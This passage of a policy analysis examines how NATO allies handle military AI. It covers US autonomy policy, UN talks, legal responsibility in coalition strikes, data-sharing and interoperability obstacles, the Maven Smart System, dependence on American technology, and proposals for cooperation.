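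Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists. The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and hopes to have it operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the internal guidance for setting it up.

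Congress has pushed back a little. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes a law on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly then added a provision to the next defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. An ally planning several years ahead can't be sure which version of American policy will apply.

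The allies disagreed at a conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Belgium was the only NATO member among seven countries that proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines that kill without human control. Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists accused both of blocking stronger language. On November 21 the governments agreed to start developing rules, with a text due by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

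This is some progress after 13 years of talks, though ABC News described the effort to set firm rules as stalled. Allies will have no new treaty to settle their differences over human control until at least 2028.

### An ally proposes a target

Suppose American and Belgian forces are fighting under NATO command. American software combines drone video with intercepted radio signals, rates eight trucks parked beside a village as very likely to contain ammunition, and proposes a strike on them. An American officer wants to approve the strike within 20 minutes, before the trucks move. The Americans ask Belgium for footage from a nearby drone, a tanker to refuel the strike aircraft, and two fighters to join the attack. The legal rules that apply to this hypothetical case are real.

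If Belgian aircraft carry out the strike, Belgium's obligations apply in full because its pilots would drop the bombs. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In NATO air operations, a national officer, often called the "red card holder", can refuse a target for that country's aircraft. The Belgian officer would want to know what the software relied on, whether anyone had independently checked its conclusion, and whether testers had tried it on trucks parked near houses. If the answers are secret or take an hour, the officer should refuse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing warned of this kind of time pressure.

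A tanker crew that supplies fuel for a strike doesn't choose the target and may not know it. Under the general international rule on complicity, a state is responsible for helping another state break the law if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful had it done the act itself. Belgium is not complicit under this rule if an American strike breaches only a treaty that Belgium has joined and the United States has not, because the strike must be unlawful for the United States too. Belgium's own law or policy may still forbid the help. Belgium would probably supply the fuel unless it had specific reason to think the strike was illegal.

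Whether to share data may be the hardest decision, even though it looks like the smallest contribution. The footage could help the Americans hit the trucks, or it could show children playing next to them. If Belgium withholds it to avoid involvement in the strike, it may make a mistake more likely. The best answer is probably to send the footage on condition that an American analyst looks at it before anyone approves the strike, although Belgium could do little to enforce this. Separate rules on sharing data may also delay the transfer.

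Belgium could avoid some of this by declaring a national caveat before the operation, such as a rule that its aircraft will not attack a target proposed by software until a Belgian officer has verified it. Caveats are unpopular with commanders. In Afghanistan they kept some allies' troops out of the most dangerous provinces, and other allies resented carrying the burden. In Libya in 2011, Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. Still, it is much easier for a commander to plan around a restriction known in advance than to lose two aircraft 20 minutes before a strike.

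### Do common rules help?

The case for common rules is that they leave the Belgian officer with fewer questions to ask. If both countries tested targeting software in the same way and kept the same records, Belgium could rely on American results without repeating the work. NATO makes roughly this argument for its review board, which it hopes will give members a common baseline for trustworthy AI.

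One objection is that such rules slow adoption, and NATO has instructed the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that rivals will not wait. Some American military leaders have argued that the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But NATO's principles can hardly slow members much, because members are free to ignore the board. Confusion about the rules may do more harm than their strictness. A former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 recalled in *War on the Rocks* that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the original version prohibited autonomous weapons.

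The stronger objection is that common rules settle at the lowest standard everyone will accept. NATO decides by consensus, as the Geneva conference did, and both produced texts that governments with very different policies could sign. Belgium can still set stricter rules at home, but a weak common standard gives it little leverage over less strict allies.

Allies might do better to agree on evidence than on law. They are unlikely to agree on how much human control is enough, but they could require every targeting system to come with a test report and a log of its recommendations and who approved them. Those records would let the Belgian officer apply Belgian law to American software. The United States would have to be willing to share them, which would be a big step for a defense department that won't publicly discuss its reviews of particular weapons.

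## What stops allied AI systems from working together

Even if the United States agreed to share its test reports and logs, a Belgian officer might be unable to open the files, or American rules might forbid sending them to Belgium. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces, systems and procedures to work together in one operation. For AI, it has several layers, from file formats to the habits of staff officers, and a failure in any one of them can prevent an ally from taking part.

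### Where the layers fail

The most basic obstacle is incompatible data formats. A French radar may be unable to send raw data to an Israeli command system simply because the manufacturers use different software, according to *NATO's digital arsenal*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Link 16, NATO's standard for exchanging battlefield data, only partly solves this. It carries "tracks", such as an identified aircraft and its position, and each radar discards the echoes it can't identify before it sends anything. As a result, no computer can compare faint echoes from different radars that together might have revealed a drone.

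Inconsistent labels cause failures that are harder to notice, because the files open normally and no error message appears. If one army's analysts label every armored vehicle a tank and another's separate tanks from troop carriers, a model trained on both sets of images will confuse the two types of vehicle.

Releasability rules determine which information, and which products made from it, a country may share with which allies. Zuber and Herr (2026) point out in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, an Atlantic Council paper, that NATO has no central intelligence agency and relies on voluntary sharing by 32 national services. A country usually protects its sources by sharing a finished report and keeping the raw images or intercepts to itself. The report may be enough for a human reader, but developers need the raw material to train a model, and allies need it to check one. Countries also worry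 about how an ally will use the material. Lin-Greenberg (2020) mentions in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

The NATO standardization agreement STANAG 4774 sets out how to write a security label that a computer can read, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to attach it to a file. Software can then stop a file marked for American and British readers only from reaching a Belgian user. A government still has to choose the label, and AI makes the choice harder. It isn't obvious how to label a model trained on one country's secret images, or a report that combines data from four countries. The cautious approach is to apply the strictest label on any of the source material, but then the most complete reports will be available to the fewest people.

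The next obstacle is computing, because France, Germany and the United States each have their own security certification for cloud providers. Zuber and Herr argue that these separate schemes hurt interoperability without improving security. The claim about security is doubtful, since France's scheme is partly meant to keep data out of reach of foreign law. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider with good reason to dislike such rules, supported their paper.

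Countries that share all their data and computers may still get different answers because their models differ. If they also use the same model, they all have its weaknesses. Lin-Greenberg warns that an enemy could plant false data with the ally whose networks are easiest to enter, and the resulting errors would spread to the other allies.

The last layer is the staff, because a shared system won't do much to coordinate the work of two officers if one accepts every recommendation and the other ignores them all. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43 percent of respondents in Turkey trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Canada. The survey covered the general public and predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what officers think now. Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable element of military AI, partly because they lose skills as they hand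 tasks to machines.

### Two reports that contradict each other

At a conference in Colorado in May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, gave an example of failure in the model layer. Two members each train a national AI model on their own imagery, with their own labels and priorities. They send a NATO commander contradictory reports, and the commander has to decide which to use and how far to trust it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026).

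To add some invented details, say Country A reports a mobile missile launcher in a forest clearing, with "90 percent" confidence, while Country B reports a logging truck. With nothing else to go on, the commander will probably believe the country with the better reputation. Lynch wants common standards for documenting models, which might produce a record like this:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
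| Model | Updated last month | Updated last year |
| Training data | Satellite photographs, mostly of open ground | Radar images, including forests |
| Assumptions | Any long eight-wheeled vehicle may be a launcher | A launcher must have a visible launch tube |
| Confidence, from tests | Flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other large vehicles | Flags 60% of launchers and 1% of other large vehicles |

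Country A's 90 percent is the share of real launchers that its model finds, not the chance that this vehicle is one. If one in 50 large vehicles in the area is a launcher, 1,000 of them include 20 launchers. A's model flags 18 of those launchers and 49 of the 980 other vehicles, so 18 of its 67 alerts, or 27 percent, are right. B's model would miss about 7 of those 18 launchers but clear nearly all of the 49 others. So when A's model flags a vehicle and B's doesn't, the chance that it is a launcher is about 13 percent. That is much too low for a strike but high enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look.

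This calculation assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If the record showed that both countries had trained their models on the same commercial images, the models might make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

Nobody will do this arithmetic during a battle, so the staff would have to turn the records into simple guidance beforehand. A country may also refuse to supply its record, since evidence that its model misses launchers in forests would be very useful to Russia. The records would need their own releasability rules.

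Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reported that Lynch called for one common AI model. Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as asking for "common AI model documentation", which is far cheaper and more likely what Lynch meant. A single model would prevent contradictory reports, but in this example it would also have deprived the commander of the second opinion.

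### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO's headquarters have dealt with part of the problem by buying a common platform, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. The system grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. It combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield and lets officers apply AI programs, including large language models, to it.

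NATO finalized its contract for Maven on March 25, 2025, six months after outlining its requirement, according to DefenseScoop. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*. The customer is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from Mons, Belgium. Its command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, had the software by March 2026. That month, Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes that the joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, would start to receive it in April or May. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that several European armed forces also use Maven.

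NATO (2026) announced that Maven had reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22 and had permission to run on the alliance's classified network, but NATO had yet to extend the system to all its subordinate headquarters.

Most of the published figures come from Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project. David told a conference that NATO had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Users had built just under 50 new applications by then. A few weeks later, David put the number of applications at more than 50 for 2025 alone, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, so the two counts may use different definitions.

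These figures suggest that people use the platform, but not that commanders make better decisions with it. A German general said NATO used the 2026 exercise Steadfast Deterrence to test Maven's ability to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses. This helps the people who run exercises, but it is weak evidence that the software can recognize a real tank. AFCEA also cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's war with Iran. That count is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

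Better evidence comes from people with a reason to play Maven down. A person familiar with Germany's search for an alternative said the shortlisted products would not match Palantir's capabilities, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads Allied Command Transformation, sees "no real competitor" able to deliver as quickly, The European Conservative reported in *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. However, he was also defending NATO's own purchase.

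### Lin-Greenberg's argument after six years

Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI would make it harder for allies to share the work of an operation and make decisions together. Some members would have military AI and others would not, so a few would do most of the work and resent it. This happened in the Kosovo air war of 1999, when many allies had few precision-guided bombs.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described a similar gap on September 9, 2026. "They don't have the resources that we do," he said of NATO members and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He said they also lacked American experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026), which credits the Guardian and Inside AI News with the original reports, says that allies who learn military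 AI from the Pentagon will probably end up with the same suppliers.

Ukraine is the best evidence that money isn't decisive. Its Delta system, which combines satellite, radar and drone data, cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from about 72 hours to about two minutes, according to Zuber and Herr. Their source is a Ukrainian deputy defense minister, so the figure may be exaggerated, but ECFR also rates Delta above the comparable systems of European armies. Germany complicates the argument in a different way. Lin-Greenberg counted it among the AI "haves", and it has the money and the engineers, but it has turned down the leading product because it doesn't want to rely on an American company. The 2020 article hardly discusses this kind of division.

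The argument about joint decisions is harder to test. AI shortens the time for consultation, and at Delta's speed allies would have no time to consult. But Ukraine has a single chain of command, so its experience can't show how 32 governments would cope. NATO had a milder version of this problem in the late 1970s, when its analysts estimated that the Warsaw Pact would need 14 days to prepare an attack, down from their earlier estimate of 30. That left the allies four days to decide on a response, instead of a week, so NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures.

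Lin-Greenberg and Kunertova both recommend a return to delegating some authority in advance. This makes sense for shooting down an incoming missile, but it is much less likely for offensive strikes, where it would override the national caveats and vetoes that some governments treat as a condition of taking part.

### The case for and against American technology

Buying the same American system is probably the fastest route to interoperability. According to Zuber and Herr, Maven gives all 32 members access to a common environment that can handle several levels of classification. American commands around the world already used it heavily when NATO signed up, Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

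Allies that rely on American technology can lose it if Washington withdraws access, sometimes for reasons unrelated to them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans, until July 1. An allied defense ministry that relied on either model to find flaws in its networks would have lost it for almost three weeks.

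In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They argue that it damaged trust around the world, and cite rival models that developers in China, Brazil and Japan promoted soon afterward. That is fairly weak evidence, since developers don't build such models in a few days and the order could mostly have affected only how they advertised them. But the general point about trust seems right. According to an analysis from the University of Oxford, the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk may also cause legal and operational trouble for allies that have built the company's models into shared platforms.

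Maven is less exposed to this kind of order. "There are no kill switches," Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, told Gray in October, and David says NATO's data is on NATO servers in NATO data centers. Maven also supports models from Meta and France's Mistral, which have both released models that customers can run on their own machines. Mosley's assurance is plausible, but it comes from the seller and covers only a deliberate shutdown. The US government might still be able to stop Palantir from supplying updates and security fixes, which would make the software less safe and less useful over time.

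Mosley was responding to worries about Starshield, another American product. Ukraine had reported that its Starshield satellite terminals no longer worked on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX provides the service, gave conflicting explanations, so the motive is unproven.

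American export law can also restrict European weapons. Britain and France gave Ukraine cruise missiles that relied on American mission-planning software and data. ECFR reports that Ukraine at first could not use them on targets inside Russia because Washington had to approve such strikes.

Dependence runs both ways to some extent. The German Marshall Fund (2026) counts eight contracts between the top five European defense startups and the US government, and six between the top five American startups and European governments. But these counts don't reflect the contracts' size, and the Pentagon could replace a European drone supplier far more easily than NATO could replace Maven.

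European governments are now looking for alternatives. In July 2026 the leaders of France and Germany promised a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense, with the French system Arcadia as its starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). France wants a version ready for the field by mid-2027, but German officials fear they would merely swap an American dependency for a French one (The Next Web, *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*).

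Germany is therefore choosing its own system, though a French firm, ChapsVision, is among the candidates, according to Euronews (2026). The person familiar with the search expects the winner to provide about 80 percent of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands wants a European replacement for its Palantir software within two years. If all these projects succeed, Europe will depend less on Washington but will have to connect several new systems with Maven and with one another.

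### What allies could do

The main proposals differ in cost and in how many governments must agree to them. The ratings below are rough estimates, but the dates in the third row come from the proposal itself.

| Proposal | Cost | Speed | Need for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use existing research and exchange agreements (CSET) | Low | Months | None; willing countries can start |
| Train staff, rehearse backup systems, delegate authority (Kunertova) | Low to moderate | A few years | Mainly for delegated authority |
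| Share cloud systems but leave data under national ownership (Zuber and Herr) | High | 2027 to 2029 | Yes, for binding standards |
| Put open software under multinational control (ECFR) | High | Many years | Yes, unless a smaller group builds its own |

CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021) argued that the Pentagon could begin with the scientific agreements, testing arrangements and personnel exchanges it already had. This avoids new negotiations, but countries outside those agreements gain little.

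Under Zuber and Herr's plan, each country would control its own data and decide who may see it, while shared computers would do the processing. Technical controls, such as encryption keys, would keep the cloud company's staff from reading the data. Zuber and Herr want core systems to start in 2027 and the full transition to finish by 2029, a year before NATO's current target. By then, all new cloud services would have to meet common standards.

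NATO set a precedent in Afghanistan when it built a shared network for a force from more than three dozen countries whose computers had mostly been unable to communicate. But those countries had troops in the field, which gave them a stronger incentive than a deadline would. Making the new standards mandatory would also require the consent of governments that now insist on their own security certificates.

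Lin-Greenberg suggests adding secure multiparty computation, which lets several countries run a program on their combined data without revealing that data to one another. It could ease the worry about sources, but it would make Lynch's problem worse, because nobody could inspect the images behind a surprising result.

To reduce dependence, ECFR proposes software whose code every participating government can read, with a multinational body to certify and distribute it. The proposal is modeled on Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt but none controls. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants the European Union to build its own version with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. That might be worth the money as insurance, but it would take years and could leave the alliance with separate American and European standards.

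The most promising first step is probably for a few allies to use existing agreements to exchange model records for one task, such as identifying vehicles in satellite images, and then offer the format to NATO as a draft standard. They would find out with fairly little effort whether governments will tell one another where their models fail.
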